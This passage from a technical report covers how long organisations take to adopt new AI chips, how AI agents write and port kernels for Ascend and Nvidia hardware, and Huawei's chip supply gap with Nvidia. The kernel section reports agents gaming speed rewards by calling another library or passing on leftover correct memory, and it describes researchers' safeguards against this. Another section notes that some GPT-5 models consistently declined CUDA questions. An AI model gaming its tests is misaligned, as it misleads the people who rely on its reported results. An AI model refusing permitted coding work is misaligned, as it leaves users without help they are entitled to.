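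The fastest start with known dates was at Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia said in October 2024 that training had begun 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI released Grok 3, which it had trained there, in February 2025, about seven months after training began. Nvidia helped build the cluster, and xAI had hired engineers with experience of very large training runs.

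The Swiss model Apertus is a better guide to what an organisation new to this kind of work can expect. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, trained it on the Alps supercomputer. The largest version has 70 billion parameters. Alps contains 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, and CSCS had run it as separate platforms for different sciences since early 2024. The training campaign started in early 2025, the main run took about three months, and the universities released the model in September 2025.

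CSCS had long experience with supercomputers, and the project used standard software, including PyTorch, CUDA and Nvidia's Megatron-LM training framework. The team still ran into faults at almost every layer:

- A defect in Nvidia's runtime compiler made jobs crash at start-up. The crashes were rare in tests but almost certain on large jobs, so the engineers replaced that one library.
- A bug in the Linux kernel crashed servers during long runs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had validated still contained it.
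- The GH200 lets the host processor and the GPU share memory, and Linux filled part of the GPU's memory with copies of files. CSCS cleared them before each job and rejected any server with less than 90% of its GPU memory free.
- The network sent small control messages in the same class as bulk data, so they got stuck behind it when traffic was heavy.

The scientists had also chosen an unusual activation function, and PyTorch's compiler failed on it in some software versions. CSCS engineers wrote a CUDA kernel for the function instead, which also made it about 20% faster. None of these problems came from leaving CUDA. Several came from places where Nvidia's products met someone else's, such as the Linux kernel or the network from the American company HPE, so a stack whose main parts are familiar can still cause problems when the combination is new.

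After the fixes, each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is about 304 trillion FLOP/s, or 31% of the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers. Beam's developers reached 21% on a newer Nvidia chip, so a public institution can run a large job well. But CSCS had outside help, since four of the paper's authors work for Nvidia or HPE.

The 18 to 20 months between the opening of the platforms and the release of Apertus include more than absorption time, because the scientists also had to assemble the data and design the model, and other researchers were also using Alps. The eight months or so from the start of the campaign are a better estimate, though they leave out any learning that took place in 2024.

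India's public programme falls between these two cases. The government chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a national language model on subsidised Nvidia GPUs. Ten months later, in February 2026, Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Those ten months include the wait for the GPUs, so Sarvam absorbed the hardware in less time.

### Clusters on a new stack

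The US Exascale Computing Project was the largest organised effort to prepare for new chips. Between 2016 and 2024 the Department of Energy spent about $1.8 billion on it, much of that on rewriting scientific programs and libraries for computers that didn't exist yet. Many teams moved their code to Kokkos, a library that lets one version of a program compile for several makers' GPUs. They practised on test systems with earlier chips.

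The US supercomputers Frontier and Aurora each took a year and a half or slightly more to go from installation to general use, after years of preparation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory received Frontier, which uses AMD's MI250X GPUs, in autumn 2021. Frontier passed a billion billion calculations per second on the standard benchmark in May 2022 and opened fully to users in April 2023. Argonne National Laboratory finished installing Aurora, which uses Intel GPUs, in June 2023. Aurora passed the same mark in May 2024 and opened to researchers in January 2025.

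The Finnish supercomputer LUMI also uses AMD's MI250X, and its GPUs became generally available around the start of 2023. That May the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, announced that it would train an open language model on LUMI with help from AMD. It released OLMo, with seven billion parameters, in February 2024. The institute trained the model twice, once on up to 1,024 AMD GPUs and once on 216 Nvidia GPUs, to check that its code worked on both. After two trillion tokens the two versions had almost the same test results. This is one of the few public comparisons of complete training runs on a new stack and a trusted one. The institute trained the next generation, OLMo 2, on Nvidia GPUs.

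The American company Zyphra moved faster. According to IBM and AMD, IBM made the first part of a cluster of AMD's MI300X chips available to Zyphra in early September 2025. In November, less than three months later, *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) reported that Zyphra had pre-trained ZAYA1-base, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters. But Zyphra had published training kernels for the MI300X in 2024, so it had done much of the learning before the cluster arrived.

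Its engineers adapted Megatron-LM to AMD's software and wrote their own kernels for normalisation and updating the parameters. They also measured how fast the MI300X multiplied matrices of every shape they might use, stored the best method for each shape in a table, and chose the model's dimensions to suit the chip.

One of their findings shows how an assumption carried over from Nvidia can slow a port. Eight Nvidia GPUs in a server exchange data through a switch, so any two of them can use the full speed of their links. On the MI300X each pair of GPUs has its own link, and a group of n GPUs gives each member

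$$(n-1) \times 64 \text{ gigabytes per second}$$

All eight GPUs together reach 448, while a group of four gets 43% of that and a pair gets only 64, or 14%. Code written for Nvidia often splits work across two or four GPUs, and such code would run correctly but slowly on AMD's chips. Zyphra's rule was to spread the work across all eight GPUs or not to split it at all. Engineers had to find this by measuring, but another team can now apply the published rule in an afternoon.

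Anthony and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that AMD's stack is mature enough for competitive large-scale pre-training. Their model, ZAYA1-base, uses only 760 million parameters for each token, and seven of the paper's 21 authors work for AMD or IBM. Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) is more careful and leaves much larger models to future work.

Anthropic worked with two chip makers at once. Google announced in February 2023 that Anthropic had chosen its cloud, and in November 2023 that Anthropic was using TPUs to serve Claude. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips in September 2023. In December 2024 Amazon made Trainium2 generally available and offered a fast version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on it. The 15 months between the agreement and this first public service on Trainium2 were mostly the time Amazon needed to finish the chip. Anthropic used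 the time to write low-level kernels for Trainium and work directly with the chip's designers. By October 2025 Amazon had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic.

The table compares these cases and Microsoft's work on a new accelerator, which *SIGMA* describes. A dash means the organisations have given no clear date for that stage.

| Case | Hardware available | First large run | Steady or general use | Finished model | Months to the last date | Source |
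|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar stack** | | | | | | |
| xAI, Nvidia H100 | July 2024 | July 2024 | – | February 2025 | 7 | Nvidia and xAI |
| Apertus, Nvidia GH200 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | 2025 | September 2025 | 18–20 | Coles and colleagues |
| Sarvam, Nvidia GPUs | After April 2025 | – | – | February 2026 | Under 10 | Indian government and Sarvam |
| **New stack** | | | | | | |
| Frontier, AMD MI250X | Autumn 2021 | May 2022 | April 2023 | – | About 18 | Oak Ridge |
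| Aurora, Intel GPUs | June 2023 | May 2024 | January 2025 | – | 19 | Argonne |
| OLMo on LUMI, AMD MI250X | Around January 2023 | – | – | February 2024 | About 13 | Allen Institute |
| Microsoft, unnamed accelerator | March 2025 | – | July 2025 | – | 4 | *SIGMA* |
| Zyphra, AMD MI300X | September 2025 | Autumn 2025 | – | November 2025 | Under 3 | IBM and Anthony and colleagues |
| Anthropic, Amazon Trainium2 | December 2024 | December 2024, inference | October 2025 | – | 10 | Amazon |

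### Delays that skill can't explain

Some of the time shown in the table had little to do with what engineers knew. Frontier had faulty hardware for much of 2022. That October, the Oak Ridge official in charge of it said it was failing every few hours, with faults spread across many kinds of parts. Better programmers would not have opened it much sooner. Hardware faults probably caused some of Microsoft's early disruptions too.

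A lack of power can also leave working chips unused. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. Microsoft has plenty of engineers who know Nvidia GPUs, so this delay isn't evidence of a software barrier.

Other buyers have to wait for the chips. The US government announced large chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, but it did not authorise sales until November, when it allowed up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to go to each of two state-backed companies, G42 and Humain. Measuring the Gulf's absorption time from the announcement would count six months of licensing as absorption.

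Weak demand is the hardest cause to separate from a lack of skill, because both leave chips idle in finished data centres. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing two Chinese outlets, that up to 80% of China's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. In July Reuters reported that many centres backed by local governments were running at 20 to 30% of capacity, and that Beijing was planning a national network to sell the surplus.

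Most of the reported causes were planning mistakes. Local governments and companies with no background in computing, some of them property developers, had rushed to build centres. Many were in remote regions, where cheap electricity suits training but users are too far away for fast inference. Demand then moved from training towards inference. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100 GPUs fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. The falling rent suggests a lack of customers, because if the problem had been a lack of skilled operators, customers would have bid up the price of working clusters.

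Skill did play some part. Inexperienced companies had built some of the centres badly. Reuters also reported that the mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips, which use different software, made it hard to combine them into one service, so the problem was partly one of software. There is no public figure for how much of the idle capacity is due to each of the two causes.

The 20 to 30% is the share of capacity in use, not an MFU, so the chips that had customers may have run well or badly. Reading it as a measure of skill would wrongly imply that better engineers could raise output three to five times, when they would add no output in hours that nobody has booked.

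By 2026, a year after the reports of idle centres, Chinese demand for AI chips was well above domestic supply. A shortage can coexist with idle capacity when the spare chips are old, far away or on the wrong software stack. For the same reason, an idle data centre in another country isn't good evidence that the country's engineers can't use the chips.

An outsider can sometimes tell the causes apart. Chips still in boxes suggest problems with power or construction, long queues together with many failed jobs suggest a lack of skill or faulty hardware, and empty queues together with falling rents suggest weak demand. One of these signs alone can mislead. For example, users left most of the time on Microsoft's accelerators unbooked in March 2025, and weak demand was only one possible reason.

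### What a forecaster can take from the dates

In the cases above, organisations using a familiar stack took from seven to about 20 months to reach the last dated stage, and those using a new one took from under three to 19 months. The two groups overlap almost completely, so from the table alone the choice of stack would appear to make no difference.

The new-stack teams did much of their learning before the hardware arrived, so that conclusion would be wrong. Zyphra already had its kernels, the Exascale Computing Project had prepared for years, and Anthropic was working with Amazon's chip designers. Microsoft's four months cover only the time to steady use on a cluster of about 1,600 accelerators. The new-stack half of the table includes no buyer that started learning the software only when the hardware was delivered. The attempt to run a LLaMA model on Groq's chips comes closer to that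 situation, and it took about a year and a half without ever working in general.

The makers' own engineers also helped in nearly every case. Nvidia staff worked on Colossus and Apertus, AMD staff on OLMo and Zyphra's model, and Amazon staff on Claude. The table is therefore a fair guide for a customer whose supplier wants it to succeed, but a poor one for a buyer of smuggled chips, who can't openly ask the maker for help.

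Failures are also missing from the published data, which can make the median time look much shorter than it is. Suppose six organisations finish after 3, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20 months and publish their results, while four others are still struggling after two years and publish nothing. The published median is 10.5 months, but the median for all ten is 17.5. If as many organisations failed as succeeded, there would be no median to calculate, because half the group would never have finished.

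Counting only first attempts overstates how long organisations take to absorb new hardware. Zyphra's second report appeared six months after its first and covered a complete reasoning model. Programs that use Kokkos needed less work for Intel's GPUs because their developers had already restructured them for AMD's. DeepSeek abandoned a training run on Ascend in 2025 and published production code for inference on it in 2026, though inference was the easier task. An organisation that has absorbed one unfamiliar chip should therefore need less time for the next, especially if the maker keeps the same instruction set.

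The time between two models is still a poor measure of this learning. The Swiss project released *Apertus 1.5* (2026) thirteen months after the first version. That gap is longer than the first training campaign, but the new version adds images and reasoning, so the team was working on a different problem.

A reasonable central guess is that an experienced team with support from the chip maker takes about a year to get from delivery to a finished model, with a range of three to 20 months. The fast end is realistic for a company that has done it before and is using a familiar stack. The nine cases don't establish an upper limit for an unsupported newcomer on a new stack, and they are too few to put percentages on any of these estimates.

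The uncertainty matters less the longer the buyer uses the chips. Over three years, an organisation that needs three months to absorb them has 33 useful months, and one that needs 20 has 16, so at the same speed the first does about twice as much work. Over five years, the useful months are 57 and 40, and the first does about 1.4 times as much. A difference in MFU has the same proportional effect however long the chips are used, because it affects every month of use.

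## AI agents that write and port kernels

AI agents now do some of the work that slows the adoption of an unfamiliar chip. An agent here is a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the results, so it can test and revise its own code. Most of the published evidence is about kernels.

### The loop

Suppose an engineer wants a faster normalisation kernel for an Ascend chip. The agent starts from a slow version that gives correct answers and repeats these steps:

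1. It writes a new kernel or changes part of the current one.
2. It compiles the code. If the compiler rejects it, the agent reads the error message and goes back to step 1.
3. It runs the kernel on the chip with test inputs.
4. It compares the output with the trusted version's, which is differential testing on a small scale.
5. If the answers match, it times the kernel and reads the profile. The profile might show that the vector units calculate for 10% of the time and wait for memory for the rest.
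6. It revises the kernel to fix that problem and keeps the fastest correct version so far.

The feedback matters a great deal. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, trained a ByteDance language model to write CUDA kernels with this feedback loop, and trained another version to write each kernel in a single attempt. The single-attempt version got 77% of its kernels right, and 14% beat PyTorch's compiler. The version with the loop got 99% right, and 97% beat the compiler. It also had more training, so the feedback it received while writing kernels accounts for only part of the difference.

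An agent also has to decide what to try next, because a kernel allows far more changes than anyone can test. AuraKernel, the agent that the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used on DeepSeek-V4, keeps a tree of ideas, such as "use smaller tiles" or "load less data". According to *SLAI T-Rex*, it picks the idea with the highest value of

$$c\,g + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+N)}{1+n}} - \gamma d$$

Here g is the speed-up the agent predicts, c is its confidence in that prediction, d is the difficulty, n is the number of times it has tried the idea, and N is the number of tries so far on all ideas. The constants κ and γ set the weights given to novelty and difficulty.

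For example, an agent with κ set at 0.1 might be choosing between two equally difficult ideas. The first has a predicted gain of 30% at a confidence of 0.5 and has been tried eight times. The second has a predicted gain of 10% at a confidence of 0.6 and has never been tried. Leaving out difficulty, the first scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 and the second 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21, so the agent picks the second. Without the middle term, it would keep picking the first.

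AuraKernel accepts a new version only if it is at least 2% faster, since smaller differences could be timing noise. After each success it stores the edit, the profile before it, and how the profile changed. When a later kernel has a similar profile, it looks up the edit that worked.

### What makes kernels a good task for agents

Kernel work suits agents because a kernel's speed can be measured and its output can be checked against a trusted version. The tests are also quick. Each of CUDA Agent's practice problems ran in 1 to 100 milliseconds in PyTorch's eager mode, so the agent could take up to 200 turns on one kernel.

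Agents rewarded for speed may cheat, though. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI published a kernel that it said was 150 times faster than the original. An outside programmer timed it and found it three times slower. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan et al., 2026), a Huawei benchmark for agent-written Ascend kernels, describes other tricks from earlier tests. Some submissions called Nvidia's matrix library instead of doing the calculation. Others did nothing and passed because the memory they should have filled still held the correct answer.

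Researchers have responded by protecting the tests. Dai and colleagues locked the test scripts so the agent couldn't edit them, and checked each kernel on five random inputs. CANN Bench runs each operator in a fresh process and gives credit for speed only if it can trace the work to the submitted kernel on the NPU.

CANN Bench accepts an average error of up to 0.78% and a maximum error of up to 7.8% for numbers in the bf16 format. *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026), which tests another Ascend agent, uses a tolerance of 1%. Such limits are reasonable for a single kernel in a low-precision format, but small differences can harm a large model, as China Telecom's 1% mismatch did. A team that installs an agent's kernels therefore still has to check the whole model.

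### CUDA Agent

On Nvidia GPUs, agents already beat PyTorch's compiler on most standard tests. Dai and colleagues used KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks ranging from single operators to whole model architectures. Every model in this table worked in the same loop:

| System | Correct kernels | Faster than PyTorch's compiler | Average speed relative to the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, ByteDance's model before the extra training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69× |
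| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46× |
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |

The averages count only correct kernels. CUDA Agent did best on sequences of operators, where it could fuse several steps and its kernels ran 2.8 times as fast as the compiler's. On the 50 hardest tasks, they ran only 1.5 times as fast. The comparison is with an automatic compiler, so it doesn't show whether the agent can match Nvidia's best engineers. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

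A language model made many of the 6,000 training problems by chaining up to five PyTorch operators. A kernel scored −1 if it was wrong, 1 if it was correct, 2 if it also beat eager mode by more than 5%, and 3 if it beat both eager mode and the compiler by more than 5%. Rewarding the speed-up directly worked less well, because easy kernels had the largest speed-ups. A pool of 128 Nvidia H20 GPUs ran the tests.

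The first attempt at this training collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the rarity of CUDA code, which makes up less than 0.01% of the text that language models learn from. The model therefore gave many of the tokens it needed a tiny probability, and small rounding differences between the training and inference software distorted the learning calculation. The researchers fixed this by first giving the model simpler tasks and examples of successful attempts.

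### Fewer examples for Ascend

If CUDA code is rare in training data, code for Huawei's CANN must be much rarer, and early results on Ascend were correspondingly poor. According to *AscendCraft* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote correct Ascend kernels for only 13% of test tasks. Other uncommon chips have the same problem: Gao and colleagues cite a test on AMD's NPUs in which leading models scored only about 10% for using the chip's vector units.

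Researchers then found several ways to make up for the missing examples. AscendCraft has the model write in a simpler language with stricter rules, then translates the result into Ascend C in several passes. This produced correct kernels for 47 of 52 operators. The agent in *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* reuses lessons from earlier kernels and gets 30 attempts at each operator. Gao and colleagues report that it raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83%. Another group trained a model on worked examples and on feedback from real Ascend chips. On tasks of medium difficulty, the share of the model's kernels that compiled within ten attempts rose from zero to 95.5%.

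These studies used different tasks, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. Together they suggest that thin documentation is a barrier that a chip maker or a large lab can lower. Doing so requires chips to test on and correct kernels to learn from, and Huawei's release of CANN source code makes more of those kernels available.

### How close to the chip's limit

Correct kernels may still be slow. CANN Bench, which Huawei keeps in the official CANN repository, is meant to measure how much faster an agent's kernels could run. It covers 53 operators at four levels of difficulty, from simple activation functions to sparse attention. It publishes 20 test cases per operator and hides another 80 so that nobody can tune a kernel to them. At least half of the public cases use sizes that don't fit the chip's memory transfers neatly.

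For each case, Gao and colleagues calculate the shortest possible time on the Ascend 910B2. The chip has six kinds of unit that work at once, one for matrices, one for vectors and four for moving data. The limit is

$$T_{\text{limit}} = \min_{\text{designs}} \; \max_{\text{units}} \; (\text{time the unit needs at its peak rate})$$

This extends the roofline model from two limits to six. It assumes that the units overlap perfectly and that launching the kernel takes no time, so real kernels will usually fall short of the limit. Data movement sets the limit in 63% of the cases, and matrix arithmetic does in only 11%.

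The speed score compares the new kernel with that limit and with the time of Huawei's existing kernel:

$$\text{score} = \frac{T_{\text{existing}} - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{limit}}) + (T_{\text{existing}} - T_{\text{limit}})}$$

If the existing kernel takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 40, a new kernel that takes 100 gets a speed score of 0.5, one that takes 70 gets 0.67 and one that takes 40 gets 1. Speed counts for half of an operator's total score, accuracy for 30% and successful compilation for 20%, so a kernel that is always correct and as fast as Huawei's gets 75 out of 100.

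Gao and colleagues published the tests without scores for agents because the leaderboard wasn't ready. The best evidence on improving existing Ascend kernels is *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark from the Shenzhen institute that built AuraKernel. Agents must speed up kernels that already work, using input sizes from real training and inference jobs. The institute tested leading models with several agent programs on the 17 easiest of its 48 tasks. About 70% of the combinations of model and agent program achieved an average speed-up below 1.2 times.

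That figure may be modest because the agents missed improvements or because the original kernels were already close to the chip's limit. Speed-ups alone can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the kernels with a limit like the one in CANN Bench could.

AuraKernel's results fit the second explanation fairly well. The solver first sets the tile sizes and identifies the slowest stage, so the agent doesn't waste attempts on the others. The agent made sparse attention, which Huawei's engineers had already written in Ascend C, 1.09 to 1.24 times as fast. It made 14 kernels written in the more general Triton language 2.06 times as fast on average. The largest gain was in a normalisation kernel, which became 11.9 times as fast. That kernel had been handling one part of its input at a time, leaving the vector units mostly idle. Kernels that were already using all the available memory bandwidth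 gained only a few per cent.

A large gain on one kernel may hardly change the whole job. If a kernel takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

In one of AscendGYM's examples, a normalisation kernel takes 8.77% of the computing time when a small Qwen model reads a prompt. Making the kernel 1.2 times as fast cuts the total time by 1.5%, and doubling its speed cuts it by 4.4%. An agent therefore has to improve many kernels before a user notices a difference, but unlike a small team of engineers, it can work on many at once.

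### TrainBridge

A port to Ascend often loses speed between kernels as well as inside them, because it may lack the fusion that PyTorch's compiler provides on Nvidia GPUs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainBridge* that the available Ascend compiler couldn't produce a working version of their main test program, so the program ran in eager mode.

TrainBridge's agent learns from the optimizations that Nvidia's compiler makes. It runs the same program on GPUs with and without compilation and notes what the compiler removed, merged or rearranged. It then looks for the same waste in the Ascend version and writes a fix that suits the chip. In a second stage, it uses the Ascend profile to find problems that don't show up in the GPU comparison, such as communication delays.

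One example is a step that shifts some of the model's data by one token. In eager mode, the original code made a series of copies that the GPU compiler had eliminated. The agent rewrote the step to avoid these copies, which cut the step's running time from 2.6 milliseconds to 0.5.

The main test was Modded-NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Programmers have improved the GPU code through dozens of record-breaking versions. For record 50, the times on eight chips were:

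| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, compiled | 128 seconds |
| Nvidia H100, eager mode | 338 seconds |
| Ascend 910C, first working port | 563 seconds |
| Ascend, after a general coding agent | 419 seconds |
| Ascend, after an agent guided by profiles alone | 334 seconds |
| Ascend, after TrainBridge | 283 seconds |

All three agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-SOL and worked for up to 12 hours each. The 419- and 283-second figures are averages of three runs, and the 334-second figure is from a single run. TrainBridge reached 257 seconds when given up to 18 hours.

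These times allow a rough split between the effects of hardware and software. Chen and colleagues estimate that the Ascend 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, which alone would make it 1.3 times slower. The first port was 4.4 times slower, leaving a factor of about 3.3 for everything else. After 18 hours of tuning, that factor had fallen to 1.5. Some of the remaining gap may still be due to hardware, since the chips also differ in memory and links, which peak arithmetic speed doesn't measure.

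Across 27 of the contest's records, TrainBridge made the Ascend ports 1.95 times as fast on average and cut the gap with the GPUs from 4.0 times to 2.0. On four other programs, which trained image, language and combined models, the average speedup was 1.7 times. Code loses more speed in porting when it has been tuned more heavily for Nvidia GPUs. The first port of record 2 was twice as slow as the GPU version, and TrainBridge reduced that to 1.2 times. By record 50, contestants had tuned the GPU code much further, and the port lost more speed.

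The method has only run on single machines with up to eight chips and, like checking a port against a CUDA version, it requires access to Nvidia GPUs. Tuning takes 12 hours on the same chips as the runs themselves and saves 280 seconds per run, so it saves time overall only after about 154 runs. For a run that lasts weeks, the tuning time would be trivial, but such runs use thousands of chips, and Chen and colleagues leave those to future work.

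*SLAI T-Rex* reports that ready-made collections of advice can narrow an agent's search on Ascend. This may not contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because TrainBridge offers a different kind of help. It supplies evidence about the program the agent is tuning, whereas a general guide gives rules that may suit another chip or matrix size.

### Work that agents do less well

Agents can't rely on repeated trials to solve problems that appear only at scale. An hour-long test on 8,192 chips uses 1,024 times as many chip-hours as one on eight chips, so 200 attempts are impractical. An agent also can't find a fault on a smaller system if the fault barely shows there, as with China Telecom's crowded host processors. When a hardware fault happens only once a day, the agent has few results to compare.

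OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work than kernels, estimating how often the company's agents finish its research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

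The 79% is encouraging for a buyer without experienced operators, because operators spend much of their day watching for trouble. But spotting that a run has gone wrong is easier than finding the damaged part, and OpenAI's agents work on systems that its engineers know well. The 25% seems low compared with the kernel results, likely in part because serving code has to meet many requirements at once, including speed under changing loads and combinations of features, and no single test covers them all. The figure also counts only work that agents finished alone, so the other attempts may still have helped the engineers who took over.

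The heaviest users of agents among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Do agents weaken CUDA's hold?

Cheaper porting helps all of Nvidia's competitors. AMD, Google and Amazon can use the same loop as Huawei, and each needs only chips to test on and correct kernels to compare with. If agents cut the extra cost of moving to another stack from the researcher's 50% to 20%, a buyer who spends 70% of a project's budget on chips would need a 24% discount on them to break even, instead of 48%.

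Agents help Nvidia's users too. Suppose a kernel ported to another chip runs at half the speed of the Nvidia version. If agents double the port's speed and the Nvidia version stays the same, the two run equally fast. If agents also make the Nvidia version 1.5 times as fast, the port runs at two-thirds of the Nvidia version's speed. Agents also have far more CUDA code to learn from, and a model trained on thousands of good CUDA kernels needs fewer attempts to write another.

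For a model whose design stays the same, agents should still help Nvidia's competitors more than Nvidia. No kernel can run faster than its chip allows, and Nvidia's best kernels are probably closer to that limit, so an agent has less left to improve. Over time, the performance gap would shrink towards the difference in hardware alone. However, AI labs keep changing their designs. Gao and colleagues expect the number of operators and number formats to outgrow what people can write by hand, and each new one reopens the gap, since the CUDA version usually comes first. TrainBridge depends on a CUDA version existing, because it can only copy what Nvidia's compiler has already done.

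Agents do little to weaken the other ties to Nvidia, such as providers' operating experience and the trust built over millions of hours of use by others. Even when an agent can write a kernel in an afternoon, a company still has to decide whether to rely on it for a month of training.

### Who can use the strongest agents

American companies make the strongest models and limit who can use them. OpenAI cut off API access from China in July 2024, and since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms. A model can also refuse a particular kind of work. Dai and colleagues left GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 out of their comparison because the models consistently declined to answer questions about CUDA, but they don't explain why the models refused. *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining*, though, used an agent running on GPT-5.2 to write Ascend kernels.

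These limits do not always hold. Chen and colleagues, who work in Shenzhen, ran TrainBridge on two American models, GPT-5.6-SOL and Claude Opus 4.8. A lab can also train its own agent, as ByteDance and Tsinghua University did. Their model was well behind Claude Opus 4.5 on CUDA kernels before training and well ahead of it afterward. The training required a large base model and 128 GPUs just to run the tests, so it is an option for a company like ByteDance or Huawei. A smaller lab would depend on what those companies release, or on open models with general coding skill but little knowledge of CANN.

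## Whether skill or the supply of chips is the tighter limit

Published kernels and AI agents help an organisation get more work out of the chips it already has, while the alternative is to buy or rent more. Doubling MFU raises output about as much as doubling the number of chips. Skill is the tighter limit for an organisation that runs far below what good engineers achieve on the same hardware. Once it runs close to that level, better code can add little, and the supply of chips becomes the tighter limit.

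### Huawei's output and Nvidia's in the same units

The research group Epoch AI measures chip production in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate for 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a peak of about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, so it counts as about half an H100. The Ascend 910C doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic natively, so Epoch compares 16-bit rates instead and counts it as about three-quarters of an H100.

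They expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The last column follows from those ratios:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese-made | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Three-quarters Chinese-made, the rest smuggled | 160,000 |

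Huawei's total of 870,000 H100-equivalents is close to the published figure of 880,000. Nvidia should ship about 5.9 million chips, most of them much faster, for a total of 23 million H100-equivalents. That is 26 times Huawei's output, a ratio Somala and Bye round to 25. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its output would be 6% of Nvidia's, so Nvidia's would be about 17 times as large.

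The largest well-documented software gain on Ascend is the Shenzhen institute's, which raised MFU 2.93-fold. If every Ascend chip gained as much, the gap would shrink to

$$\frac{25}{2.93} \approx 8.5$$

This compares a whole company's output with a single training job, which requires large assumptions. The gain would have to carry over from one model on the 910C to every chip Huawei makes, and from training to inference. Every Ascend user would also have to start from public code as slow as the institute's, but DeepSeek has already rewritten its kernels and would gain much less.

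The figure of 8.5 also assumes that Nvidia's customers run their chips at the institute's starting MFU of 11.67% and never improve. The factor of 25 compares peak speeds only. To compare the work that the chips do, it has to be multiplied by the ratio of the two MFUs:

| MFU on Nvidia chips | Gap if Ascend runs at 11.67% | Gap if Ascend runs at 34.22% |
|---|---|---|
| 11.67% | 25 | 8.5 |
| 21%, as in Beam's pre-training | 45 | 15 |
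| 31%, as in the Swiss Apertus project | 66 | 23 |

In the lower rows, which are more realistic, good software on Ascend mostly cancels the disadvantage of bad software. Even if Ascend chips ran at 100% of their peak, which no chip does, Nvidia chips running at 21% would do about five times as much work in total.

Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and China Money Network puts domestic supply from all makers at 3.5 million chips in 2026. If the other companies' chips were as fast on average as Huawei's, China's total would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's lead would be about 11 times. A 2.93-fold gain would cut that to just under four times. But the 23 million figure for Nvidia leaves out Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs, which would widen the gap.

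Software also matters a lot on Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which one rack of Nvidia GPUs produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with the vLLM inference engine and 9,228 with SGLang, nearly five times as many. Differences that large can make one lab far more productive than another, but they don't help Huawei catch up, because Nvidia's customers can switch engines too.

### Why the supply gap will last

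Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and that stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI therefore also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

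| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

These gaps are much larger than 25 times because they leave out chips that use foreign or slower memory. The shortage eases as Chinese memory makers expand, but Nvidia's chips also improve and their lead grows. The total gap in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, is smaller, at 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028.

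Smuggling memory wouldn't close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provided, it would still make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028. Nearly all of these numbers depend on guesses about factory yields and allocations two or more years ahead, but the errors would have to be very large for a threefold software gain to close the gap.

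The chip shortage also limits the largest sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship campus in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect the Huawei campus to remain far behind until at least 2028.

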